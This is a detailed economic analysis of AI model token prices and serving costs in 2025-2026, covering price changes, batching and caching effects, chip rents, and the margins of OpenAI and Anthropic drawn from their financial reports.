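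Two of these prices were supposed to be temporary. Anthropic made Sonnet 5's launch discount permanent in August. OpenAI said its August price cut for GPT-5.6 Sol would last three months, but overfeed.news recorded no increase when that period ended in late November. However, *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* identifies two heavily used models whose makers raised the introductory price once customers had adopted them: Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Flash in August 2026.

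Tunguz reasonably wrote in May 2026, before these cuts, that flagship prices were rising. Google had raised the prices of all its models, and OpenAI's flagship had become more expensive after a long decline. Anthropic was the exception, with stable prices and cheaper top models. Tunguz compared GPT-5.5 at $5 for input and $30 for output, Claude Opus 4.7 at $5 and $25, and Gemini 3.1 Pro at $2 and $12. He took the increases as a sign that cash was tight and that the companies now cared more about margins than market share.

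The price of OpenAI's leading general model fell from $37.50 per million tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023 to $4.38 for GPT-4o in August 2024, then rose to $11.25 for GPT-5.5. These figures use Epoch AI's average of three parts input to one part output. Whether later cuts have reversed the rise depends on which model counts as the flagship. GPT-6.2 Sol, from the line that directly succeeded GPT-5.5, costs $4, slightly less than GPT-4o. But OpenAI has also introduced a more expensive tier, Astra, which started at $20 and now costs $16. The company's best model therefore costs more per token than it did in 2024, although Sol is far better than GPT-4o at about the same price.

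A customer who stays with one model rarely sees its price change. Of the 374 paid models on OpenRouter in November, 83% kept the same list price all month. The makers of closed models, which only they or their partners can sell, changed the price of 3% of them. Anthropic changed none of its list prices between late August and the end of November, and instead launched new models at lower prices.

Open-weight models, which any company may host, accounted for 97% of the price changes in the 90 days that overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) covers. Many of these changes were later reversed. The input price of GLM 5.3 Flash fell from 15 cents to about 2 cents during October and was back at 15 cents a month later. Across all models in November, there were 129 price cuts and 123 increases. A low price on an open-weight model can therefore disappear before a business has finished building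 an agent around it, although the business can look for another host.

### What customers pay on average

Several companies can see what customers actually spend, and their figures all fell in the second half of 2026. Roytburg reports that the average in the Ramp AI Index was 68 cents per million tokens in September, 41% below its March 2026 peak of $1.15. Businesses paid an average of 48 cents for OpenAI's tokens and 90 cents for Anthropic's. Tunguz (2026) reports in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* that by mid-November the overall average was 46% of its January 2025 level. That is a decline of about a third per year.

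Vercel, which runs a gateway that passes developers' requests to different models, publishes a similar series in its AI Gateway Production Index. Woolf reproduces the October edition, in which the cost per token had fallen to 43.3% of its April level. Roytburg cites a June note in which the trading firm Citadel Securities wrote that the LLM Expenditure Index, published by the data provider Silicon Data, had begun to fall, as a few technology companies kept paying for frontier models and the rest of the economy used cheaper ones.

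OpenRouter recorded the steepest drop. The average price of a paid token there fell by 83% between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). The figures come from OpenRouter's own analysis, which Kedrosky's *Chart of the Day* (2026) also cites. They exclude subscriptions, free models and anything customers buy directly from the model companies.

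These averages can fall even if no company changes a price. Suppose a business uses 10 million tokens a month from a model that costs $2 per million. It then starts sorting its email with a second model, which costs 20 cents per million, and uses 30 million tokens a month for that. Its average price drops from $2 to 65 cents per million, although neither model's price has changed and the monthly bill has risen from $20 to $26. If the business had instead moved half of its original work to the cheaper model, the average would have fallen to $1.10 and the bill to $11.

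OpenRouter customers used 39% more tokens in the four weeks to mid-November than in the previous four weeks for about the same money, so the average price per token fell by roughly 28%. Yet most list prices did not change in November, and increases were almost as common as cuts. Cuts on a few popular open-weight models may explain some of the fall, but much of it probably came from customers choosing cheaper models, including newly launched ones, or using caching more.

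In Ramp's data, frontier models' share of usage fell from about 53% in early August to 45% in September. Ramp's chief economist told Roytburg that the average price fell both because of price cuts and because customers switched to cheaper models, and that some companies now steer employees away from the most expensive models by default.

The averages also depend on whose spending they include. YipitData's *What Can Nearly 2 Quadrillion Annualized Tokens Tell Us About LLM Pricing* (2026) covers both OpenRouter's customers and large businesses that buy models through cloud companies. Its average fell 39% in the second half of 2025 but only 6% from January to May 2026. By the end of March, OpenRouter's customers were paying about 15% less than at the start of the year, while the large businesses' prices had hardly changed and they were moving more of their work to expensive models. Ramp's data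 include card spending but not contracts signed directly with a provider or purchases through cloud marketplaces. Tunguz notes that those marketplaces bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue.

Token prices were slow to fall in early 2026, which helps to explain why the two camps could both cite recent data. Ramp's average peaked in March, YipitData's barely fell before June, and Zhu's capability-adjusted index did not fall between January and July. Tunguz's warning about rising flagship prices dates from the middle of this plateau, before the large cuts.

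### The price that matters for an agent

The effective price is a poor predictor of what a computer-use agent costs to run. At Ramp's September average of 68 cents, the 100-step task would cost about $7.10. Opus 5.5 is far from the cheapest model, but the task costs $3.45 at its list prices because the agent reads so much of its input from the cache.

The average price per token is even more misleading for longer tasks, because it can fall while the cost of each task rises. The expense claim costs one dollar on Opus 5.5, or 47 cents per million tokens. A 200-step task costs $10.90, but only 27 cents per million tokens, because a larger share of its input is cached.

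An operator can get a better estimate by taking the list prices of the cheapest model that does the job reliably and weighting them by the agent's own mix of fresh input, cached input and output. This gives a constant-capability price for that particular job, which the published studies do not measure. Epoch AI's six original benchmarks and the five in its update test knowledge, reasoning, coding and games, but none requires a model to operate a computer. The average that Epoch AI used in 2025, three parts input to one part output, also ignores caching, as does Zhu's index. By Epoch AI's average, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both cost $20 per million tokens, although the example task costs 56% less on the newer model.

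The operator's savings therefore depend on how difficult the work is. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the short tasks in the revised OSWorld benchmark, at the same list prices as Opus 5. If Opus 5.5 is at least as good at such tasks, that level of performance became about 50% cheaper within months, and smaller models may lower the price further. On the long tasks of *OSWorld 2.0*, even Opus 4.8 with the StateAct harness completed only 26.9%. A business that wants an agent for long tasks needs the best model available, and the price of the best model has fallen much more slowly than the price of matching an older model's performance.

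The operator also has to switch models to benefit. An operator that stayed with Opus 5 after September would still pay $6.86 at list prices for a task that costs $3.45 on Opus 5.5. Before switching, someone has to check that the new model still finds the right buttons and follows the existing instructions. This check can cost more than switching saves if the agent does the job only a few times a month, but it is easily worth doing for thousands of expense claims.

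## Why the cost of serving a token falls, and what pushes it up

A provider can cut its prices by accepting a thinner margin, but only until the margin is gone. A decline that continues for years needs a falling serving cost:

serving cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the hardware / millions of tokens processed per hour

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can generate about 400,000 output tokens per second with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. The estimate assumes short requests of 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens each. In August 2026, the median rent for a B200, a chip of the same generation, was $6.22 an hour, according to Akash Network, a marketplace for computing power. At that rate, the rack costs $448 an hour and generates 1.44 billion output tokens. A million output tokens therefore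 cost 31 cents, including the cost of processing the accompanying eight million input tokens.

Renting chips by the hour is expensive. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of a GB200 at $1.86 an hour for a large cloud company that owns its hardware, which brings the cost of the same million tokens to 9 cents.

Both figures assume that the rack is busy all day. If it is idle half the time, each token costs twice as much, so a new data centre can cut its cost per token by keeping its racks busier. Once they are fully used, further savings have to come from cheaper hardware or from more tokens per hour on each rack.

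### Sharing one model between many users

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each one the chips have to fetch the model's parameters from memory. Kimi K2.6 takes up about 500 gigabytes, which the rack needs 0.87 milliseconds to read. Batching lets many users share that read. In Epoch AI's model, the time in milliseconds to serve one request from each of B users is the larger of

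869 + 0.5B and 1.5B

The 869 milliseconds are the shared reading of parameters for 1,000 output tokens. The 0.5B is the reading of each user's own history, and the 1.5B is the arithmetic. At the rent of $448 an hour, this gives:

| Users served together | Output tokens per second | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 109,000 | $1.14 |
| 400 | 374,000 | $0.33 |
| 869 | 667,000 | $0.19 |
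| 2,000 | 667,000 | $0.19 |

These are theoretical speeds. Epoch AI checked its model against measured results and lowered the peak to the 400,000 tokens per second used above.

Batching stops saving money at about 870 users because arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. With 25,000 input tokens per request, it stops at about 130 users, and agents often send far more tokens than that. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a SemiAnalysis benchmark that replays 393 recorded sessions, mostly from coding agents. The median request had 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. On Kimi K2.6, a history of that length would take up about 5 gigabytes, and the chips would have to read it again for every token they generate. With a hundred such users, the chips would have to read as much data for the users' separate histories as for the model they share.

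Fast replies also limit batching. SemiAnalysis measured the cost of AgentX sessions on Nvidia's B300 chips with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. When each user received 70 tokens per second, the system handled about 12 sessions at once at a cost of 3.7 cents per million tokens, most of them cached input. At 151 tokens per second, it handled about two, and the cost rose to 12.1 cents. Four of the five systems listed in SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* could not deliver 200 tokens per second on these sessions, and the fifth had no data. An agent that files expense claims overnight can work with slow replies, so it costs less to serve than one that keeps an employee waiting.

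### Doing less work for each token

Most large open-weight models are now mixtures of experts, which divide their parameters into groups, called experts, and use only a few groups for each token. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters per token, and DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion of 1.6 trillion, or about 3% in each case. Applying the parameters therefore takes about a thirtieth of the arithmetic it would in a conventional model of the same size. The memory still has to hold all the parameters, and with more than about 100 users at once, the chips read nearly all of them because different users' tokens use different experts.

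This design suits screenshots because each new one is fresh input, and arithmetic limits how fast a model reads fresh input. It helps less when the model writes output in a long session, because the chips then spend much of their time reading the history.

Lower numerical precision reduces both the arithmetic and the amount of data read from memory. Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 gigabytes with each parameter stored in 4 bits, and would take up a terabyte at 8 bits. In Epoch AI's model, going from 8 bits to 4 would cut the cost by almost half for a batch of 100 short requests. A long session would gain less, because its history would still be stored at 8 bits.

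Speculative decoding speeds up only the writing. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass, keeping those that match its own predictions. One reading of the parameters can therefore yield several tokens. Epoch AI estimates that this triples writing speed at a given batch size but raises total output by only 1.6 to 2 times, because reading the prompt takes as long as before. The 100-step example task has about seven tokens of new input for each token of output, close to Epoch AI's ratio of eight to one, so a similar gain is plausible for a computer-use agent if the provider has stored the earlier history.

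### Reading and writing on separate machines

Processing a prompt keeps the chips busy with arithmetic and leaves their memory connections mostly idle, while generating a response does the reverse. A provider can therefore run the two stages on separate groups of machines, each set up for its stage.

In SemiAnalysis' results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, Nvidia's GB300 racks, which split the work in this way, cost 0.9 cents per million tokens at 70 tokens per second, against 3.7 cents for B300 servers. The real advantage of splitting is probably smaller, because the racks also have faster links between chips. SemiAnalysis also warns that its method counts only the reading or the writing chips of a split system, so the costs are not directly comparable. At 151 tokens per second, the racks cost more than the servers, at 17.9 cents against 12.1. Quilici and colleagues found that on AMD's MI355X chips,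 splitting brought only slight gains at high volume and made fast replies slower.

The split also requires the reading machines to send each user's history to the writing machines. For one model in the AgentX tests, the slowest 1% of transfers took almost 27 seconds until engineers fixed the software, which cut this to an eighth of a second. Long agent sessions have the most to transfer, and they also need a different balance of machines. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that computer use and chat can differ substantially in how much arithmetic they need relative to memory.

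A provider can get some of the same benefit on a single machine by processing one user's prompt while generating another user's answer. In Epoch AI's model, a batch of 869 short requests takes 2.2 seconds if the two stages run one after the other and 1.3 seconds if they overlap.

### Storing earlier work

Storing earlier computation matters most for agents, since almost all of their input repeats the previous request. In one test that Quilici and colleagues describe, loading the stored results for 32,000 tokens from ordinary server memory took 0.32 seconds, while recomputing them took 2.5 seconds. With DeepSeek V4, moving stored results to server memory when the chips' own memory was full raised output by 82% compared with recomputing them, which cuts the cost per token by about 45%.

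The provider also has to send each request to the machine that holds the right history. In a test of the model MiniMax M3, requests kept arriving at the wrong chips, and the system reused only 29% of its input when it could have reused 96%. It processed 40% fewer tokens than a simpler arrangement, and replies took more than three times as long to begin.

This storage can work as well for screenshots as for text, as long as the harness leaves the old screenshots in place. But the published gains and those in AgentPerf, a similar benchmark from Artificial Analysis, come from coding sessions. An agent that works through the screen has more images to process, so its gains may differ.

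### Newer chips

A new chip usually costs more per hour than the one before it, and it has to process enough extra tokens in that hour to make up the difference. SemiAnalysis puts the hourly cost of owning Nvidia's latest chip, Vera Rubin, at $3.61, against $2.31 for the GB300. Vera Rubin is therefore cheaper per token only if it processes more than about 1.56 times as many tokens per hour as the GB300.

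Nvidia's own figures are far above that threshold. Koparkar (2026) reports in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* that Vera Rubin racks process up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as GB300 racks on coding-agent sessions, at as little as 1/35 of the cost per token. NVIDIA (2026) reported in November that Vera Rubin led the agent results of MLPerf Endpoints, a hardware benchmark.

The words "up to" matter because comparing systems at a speed the older one can barely reach produces an enormous ratio, which customers who accept slower replies will not see. GB300 racks could serve only about one DeepSeek session at 151 tokens per second, compared with about 530 at 70. Nvidia's claims for the previous generation also depend heavily on the workload. Converge Digest reports that the GB300 was up to 35 times cheaper per token than Nvidia's older Hopper chips for fast replies, but only 1.5 times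 cheaper than the GB200 with 128,000 tokens of context.

SemiAnalysis found a smaller but still large gain in its own tests. On agent sessions with the model Qwen3.5, the B300 processed 12 times as many tokens per dollar as the H100, a Hopper chip. Part of the gain came from 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100's hardware doesn't support.

*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that the amount of agent work all AI chips sold to date could do grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. The gap arises because the measure, described in Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, also counts memory and the links between chips, which have improved more than arithmetic and matter more for long sessions. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.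 The rest of the growth came from more computing power, much of it bought with more money, so serving costs did not fall 4.6-fold. Epoch AI expects the growth to slow.

### Smaller models

A provider can also replace a model with a smaller one that does the same work, often by training the smaller model on the larger one's answers. This reduces the arithmetic, the memory and the reading. Epoch AI notes that Kimi K2.6 came close to the capability score GPT-5 had reached the previous August and sold for less than a seventh of GPT-5.5's output price. Epoch AI guesses that Kimi K2.6 is also much smaller than GPT-5.5, but OpenAI does not publish its models' sizes.

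A model's design can affect its serving cost as much as its size does. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* compares models on B300 chips at 100 tokens per second. GLM 5.3, with 744 billion parameters, cost 3 cents per million tokens, and Qwen3.5, with 397 billion, cost 0.7 cents. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is larger than Qwen3.5, with 552 billion parameters, but cost only 0.1 cents. A cheaper model helps an operator only if it can do the job.

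Anthropic's statement that Opus 5.5 takes less computing power to serve than Opus 5 suggests that closed models are following the same path. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reports the company's estimate that typical workloads cost customers 40% less on the newer model. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5*, explains that this estimate combines lower prices with fewer tokens per task. The price of cached input fell by 60% and the other prices by 20%, so if cached input made up half of the old bill, the new prices alone would account for the whole 40%. The estimate doesn't measure the saving in computing power, which could be larger or smaller.

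### Which savings can be repeated

Many of these savings are available only once. A provider that already fills its batches and splits reading from writing can only refine both. In a well-run agent service, more than 95% of the input already comes from storage, and most of the rest is new text and images that the model has to read anyway. Providers can reduce precision only a little further. Going from 16 bits to 4 halved the size of each parameter twice, and halving it again would leave two bits, enough to distinguish only four values.

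New chips are a more dependable source of savings. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) describes a jump in performance each year from new hardware and smaller gains almost daily from software. Smaller models can also keep improving, since each frontier model gives developers a new target to match.

Gains from better serving software have been surprisingly large. In SemiAnalysis' tests of Nvidia's serving software, output per chip doubled at some speeds between October 2025 and February 2026 (TechBriefly, 2026). For agent sessions, *Agentic inference costs* compares nine SemiAnalysis tests from autumn 2026 with tests of the same model on the same hardware 30 to 60 days earlier. The cost fell by 21% to 72% in eight cases and rose by 7% in the other.

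Costs cannot keep halving every month or two for long on the same hardware. Epoch AI estimates that real systems achieve about 65% of the chips' maximum arithmetic speed and 30% of their maximum memory speed. Perfect software could therefore speed up the same calculations by at most 1.5 times where arithmetic is the bottleneck and 3.3 times where memory is. The second figure is probably too high, because the 30% also reflects time that chips spend exchanging data with each other.

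Each new model also erases part of the gain from software. In the first week after the release of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, the standard version of the serving program vLLM was unusable for long agent sessions on AMD's MI355X chips. Engineers can then make large improvements, but some of that work only restores the efficiency they had already reached with older models.

### Rising rents and memory prices

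While throughput improved, the hourly cost of hardware rose. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, even though the chip should get cheaper as it ages. If throughput had stayed the same, that increase alone would have made each token 38% more expensive to serve.

Chip rental prices were still rising in the autumn. Spheron, which rents out chips itself, reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand H100 price to $4.50 an hour in October 2026. Another provider, Hyperbolic, more than doubled its price from $1.50. Spheron's own price was $2.39, so customers could still pay much less than Nebius charged.

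Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks posted prices at 75 providers. The median for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Part of this increase came from more powerful chips joining the group, which in 2024 must have contained little besides AMD's MI300X. The median for chips released between 2020 and 2023, including the H100, rose from $1.35 to $1.60, while the median for older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The price of the B200 alone rose more modestly, from just under $5 in January 2026 to between $5.50 and $5.80 by the summer, according to Digital Citizen.

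These rents are far above the cost of owning a chip. SemiAnalysis puts that cost at $1.73 an hour for a B200, little more than a quarter of the August rent. Some of the difference covers idle hours and the higher prices that small cloud companies pay for hardware compared with the largest ones, but a large part probably reflects scarcity and could disappear if supply caught up. A provider that owns its chips, or signed a long contract before the increase, doesn't pay the higher rent yet.

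Supply may take a long time to catch up with demand. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand, by its rough measures, was growing about tenfold. It expected a shortage that would raise prices for the largest models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. The demand figures include tokens from small models, so they may overstate demand for large ones.

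Memory is also becoming more expensive, which particularly hurts agents because their long histories need so much of it. Akash Network cites a forecast by the market researcher TrendForce that contract prices for server memory would rise by 13 to 18% in the third quarter of 2026 and keep rising through the second half of 2027. It also cites Morgan Stanley's estimate that a Vera Rubin rack costs about $7.8 million, compared with $3.99 million for a GB300 rack, with memory content up by about 435%. If a rack costs almost twice as much, a 30-fold gain in throughput would far more than offset the higher price, but a 1.5-fold gain like the one the GB300 achieved on long contexts would not.

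### Power, construction and larger models

Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Anthropic and Amazon's 1.1-gigawatt data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion. Spread over five years of continuous use, that is about $730 per megawatt-hour. Electricity at $80 per megawatt-hour, a plausible industrial price, would add only 11%. The price of power therefore matters much less than its availability. Quilici and colleagues write that AI companies seem to have unlimited money, while power is physically hard to obtain. A company that cannot get a larger grid connection can serve more tokens only by producing more of them per megawatt, which is why newer benchmarks measure output per megawatt. *The Great GPU Shortage* adds that demand for AI has raised the price of data-centre space and gas turbines, so new capacity costs more to build.

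Larger models can cancel out savings from better hardware. Quilici and colleagues believe that Claude Fable 5 is about the size of Kimi K3, whose 2.8 trillion parameters don't fit on a single B200 server. Reading that many parameters takes 2.8 times as long as reading the one trillion in Kimi K2.6. In Epoch AI's model, that would make a batch of 100 short requests about 2.7 times as expensive to serve if nothing else changed. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* says that Anthropic is building larger, slower models while other companies aim for speed and low cost. This may be one reason the price of the best model has fallen more slowly than the price of matching an older one.

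### Gartner's forecast for 2030

Gartner (2026), a market research company, predicted in March that serving a trillion-parameter model would cost providers over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025. It expects the savings to come from better chips and infrastructure, improved model design, fuller use of the hardware, specialized inference chips, and running some models on users' own devices. A 90% fall over five years is about 37% a year. Roodman and Bye's estimate of the fall in price for a fixed benchmark score is much larger, at 13-fold a year, partly because it includes savings from switching to smaller models, while Gartner keeps the model's size the same.

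Gartner modelled two sets of scenarios, one in which providers use cutting-edge chips and one in which they use a representative mix of the chips available. Costs are considerably higher with the mix. Providers cannot replace all their hardware at once, especially during a shortage, so the newest rack's performance is a poor guide to the average cost of a token.

Gartner also warned that cheap tokens would not make frontier models cheap for everyone. It expects providers to keep part of the savings and estimates that agents need 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a standard chatbot. If the cost per token falls to a tenth, an agent that uses five times as many tokens will cost half as much per task as the chatbot does today, and one that uses 30 times as many will cost three times as much. Gartner expects total spending on inference to rise, and advises software companies to send routine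 work to small models and reserve frontier models for complex, high-margin tasks.

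## Whether today's prices cover the cost of serving

A provider can cut prices because serving has become cheaper or because it has investors' money to spend. To see whether providers sell below cost, one can subtract their costs from their revenue in four steps: computing power for paying users, computing power for free users, the sales, administration and staff needed to run the service, and finally research and training. Only a provider whose revenue doesn't cover the first of these costs is selling its average token below serving cost.

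OpenAI and Anthropic both cover the first two steps. In 2025, OpenAI was at or below zero after the third step and lost heavily at the fourth. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic fell short of covering all four by no more than 4% of its revenue.

### OpenAI's conflicting margins

The Information reported a compute margin of 70% for OpenAI in October 2025. OpenAI's adjusted gross margin for the full year was 33%, while its audited accounts show a gross margin of about 43%. The same accounts show an operating loss of $20.9 billion, well above its revenue. These figures can all be right because each leaves out different costs.

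The compute margin is OpenAI's internal measure and counts only the cost of running models for paying users. The 33% figure counts free users too. In a study for Epoch AI, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, supply the numbers that connect the two. OpenAI earned about $13.1 billion in 2025, so a margin of 33% means that it spent about $8.8 billion running its models. The Information put the part spent on paying users at around $4.5 billion. Counting only that part, the margin for the year is

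(13.1 − 4.5) / 13.1 = 66%

This is close to the 70% margin for October, and would match it exactly if the margin improved slightly during the year. Free users cost about $4.3 billion and cut the margin in half.

| OpenAI in 2025 | Cost | Revenue left | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for paying users | $4.5 billion | $8.6 billion | 66% |
| Computing power for free users | $4.3 billion | $4.3 billion | 33% |
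| Everything else, including research | $25.2 billion | −$20.9 billion | −160% |

The last row comes from the audited accounts. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, these became public through Ed Zitron's reporting, which the Financial Times verified. They show revenue of $13.07 billion and total costs of $34 billion. The 43% is the share of revenue left after subtracting the $7.5 billion cost of revenue, which is the direct cost of what the company sold.

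The direct costs in the accounts are surprisingly lower than the $8.8 billion OpenAI apparently spent on running models alone, most likely because OpenAI records the cost of serving some or all of its free users under sales and marketing. Sevilla and colleagues suspect this because reported marketing costs jumped from $300 million in all of 2024 to $2 billion in the first half of 2025. Cost of revenue probably also includes the roughly 20% of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft, which the 33% margin leaves out. That payment would be $2.6 billion for 2025, and accounting rules would normally treat it as a direct cost. Adding it to the $4.5 billion for paying users gives $7.1 billion, and customer support and other small items could make up the rest. This reconstruction explains the 43% margin and is consistent with the other two, but neither company has confirmed the 20% figure.

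For a business that buys tokens for an agent, the 66% is the most relevant of these figures. It mixes metered tokens with subscriptions, but it still rules out the claim that OpenAI sells its average paid token below serving cost. Serving free users is a cost of finding customers, since some of them later subscribe, and OpenAI has begun to show advertisements to other free users.

Losses remained large in early 2026, when press reports put OpenAI's adjusted operating margin at minus 122%, meaning it spent $2.22 for every dollar of revenue. The margin for 2025 was minus 160%, but adjusted figures usually leave out pay in shares, so part of the improvement may come from the definition. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote in late November that OpenAI's revenue was heading for about $70 billion a year, up from just over $20 billion at the end of 2025. Its costs have also grown, so the higher revenue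 does not by itself mean a smaller loss.

### Whether GPT-5 paid for itself

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, have a more flattering explanation for such losses. They argue that each model earns back what it cost to develop, but by then the company is already spending more on the next one. If they are right, a company could become profitable simply by developing new models more slowly.

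Sevilla and colleagues tested whether revenue covered the cost of serving for GPT-5. OpenAI's finances are not broken down by model, so they counted everything the company sold between GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.2's on 11 December. That revenue was about $6.1 billion. They assigned the period a share of the year's inference spending in proportion to its revenue and added $0.2 billion for servers and networking, for a total cost of $4.3 billion. That leaves $1.8 billion, a gross margin of about 30%, with a plausible range of 25% to 45%. Their first version of the study had a higher margin, but new information in March 2026 led them to raise their estimate of the inference cost.

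They then subtracted $1.2 billion for the staff who ran the service (mostly stock compensation), $0.5 billion for sales and marketing, and $0.2 billion for offices, lawyers and administration. Their central estimate of the operating margin before research costs is minus 5%, with a range from minus 30% to plus 10%. Microsoft's share of revenue would have taken roughly another $1.2 billion.

Including research spending made the result much worse. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in just the four months between the releases of o3, its previous major model, and GPT-5. At $1.8 billion every four months, GPT-5 would have needed about 11 months to earn that back. It had only four months to do so, partly because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three.

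Sevilla and colleagues derived their inference cost from the 33% in the previous section, so their 30% is not independent evidence for it. Their method also assumes that the margin stayed constant throughout 2025. If it rose, GPT-5 did better than they estimate. But the audited accounts make the third step look worse than they thought. OpenAI's costs totaled $34 billion, including $8.8 billion for running models and, by their estimate, $15 billion for research. That leaves $10.2 billion in other costs, against $4.3 billion of revenue left after serving, so OpenAI would have lost $5.9 billion before any research. Without Microsoft's share, the loss would be about $3.3 billion, or 25% of revenue, near the bottom of their range. Research may instead have cost more than $15 billion, in which case these losses would be smaller.

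How much research spending to attribute to one model is also a matter of choice, as Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge, because some of the work behind GPT-5 began before o3 and some of what OpenAI learned from it went into later models. Their finding that a provider has only months to recover the cost of a frontier model is more robust. Anthropic's sales follow the same pattern. Models less than six months old brought in over 80% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?* (Armstrong, 2026). Most of those customers had presumably moved up from an older Claude model, so Anthropic had to develop a new model to keep their business.

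### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's figures are better evidence than OpenAI's because the company filed them with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to sell shares. The prospectus, known as an S-1, appeared on 26 October 2026. A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added third-quarter figures. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the 2026 figures are unaudited.

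Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, and the operating loss was $693 million. Splitting the year into quarters shows how quickly the balance shifted. (The first quarter is the first half minus the second quarter.)

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion | $33.2 billion |
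| Computing power and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion | $18.8 billion |
| Revenue left after that | 28% | 52% | 42% | 43% |
| Operating result | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | −$1.3 billion |

Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, warns that these percentages are not gross margins, because the computing bill covers more than serving customers. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, confirms that it includes training new models. The percentages are still useful as minimums. If Anthropic kept 52% of its second-quarter revenue after paying for all its computing, it kept more than 52% after paying only for the part that served customers. Other direct costs could make the true gross margin a little lower. For instance, the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of Anthropic's first-half revenue, and they may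 charge fees that are not in the computing bill.

Estimates of the gross margin vary widely. PitchBook (2026) used data on computing power, before the prospectus appeared, to estimate about 44% for the second quarter. That was probably too low, since 52% of revenue remained even after training was paid for. Galileo Research (2026) cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that the margin on inference rose from 38% to over 70% as annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to $44 billion. At 70%, serving customers would have cost $3.5 billion in the second quarter, leaving about $2.1 billion of the computing bill for training and research. The highest figure, 85%, comes from the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. If that is a margin on serving, the cost was only $1.7 billion. The SemiAnalysis figure is second-hand and the 85% may measure something else, so the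 safest figure is the 52% minimum calculated from the prospectus, which is enough to answer whether prices cover the cost of serving.

Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter, then an operating loss in the third. The company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented on short contracts, which cost significantly more than comparable capacity on its long contracts, and to a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations. Without the donation charge, which is unrelated to running models, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. The short contracts matter more for token prices, and they made up half of the quarter's computing bill. If computing power had cost the same per dollar of revenue as in the second quarter, the bill would have been $8.2 billion instead of $9.9 billion. More training may explain some of the difference, but the rest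 is the extra amount a provider pays when demand exceeds the capacity it has reserved.

The prospectus also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, about five times revenue. Nearly all of it is a revaluation, so it does not prove an enormous subsidy, though critics could read it that way. Anthropic had raised money through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. Suppose an investor lends $100 in return for shares currently worth $100, and the share price then triples. The company now owes shares worth $300, and accounting rules require it to record a $200 loss, although it has paid nothing. Parekh traces $72.4 billion of the loss to notes and similar instruments and another $8.8 billion to agreements to sell such notes. Together they slightly exceed the net loss, so other income must have offset part of them.

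The rising value of Anthropic's shares therefore caused the loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the notes have effectively been converted already. The same effect produced $21.9 billion of the $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter. OpenAI's net loss for 2025 was $60.4 billion, nearly three times its operating loss, probably for a similar reason. Revaluing investors' rights reportedly accounted for half of its net loss in the first six months of that year.

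Anthropic prefers an adjusted figure, an operating profit of $1.6 billion for the first half. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, notes that this figure leaves out pay in shares. Employees would want more cash if they did not receive shares, so the unadjusted operating result is the better guide to whether prices cover all costs. That result was a loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). If customers had paid 4% more for the same tokens, Anthropic would have broken even with all its research included.

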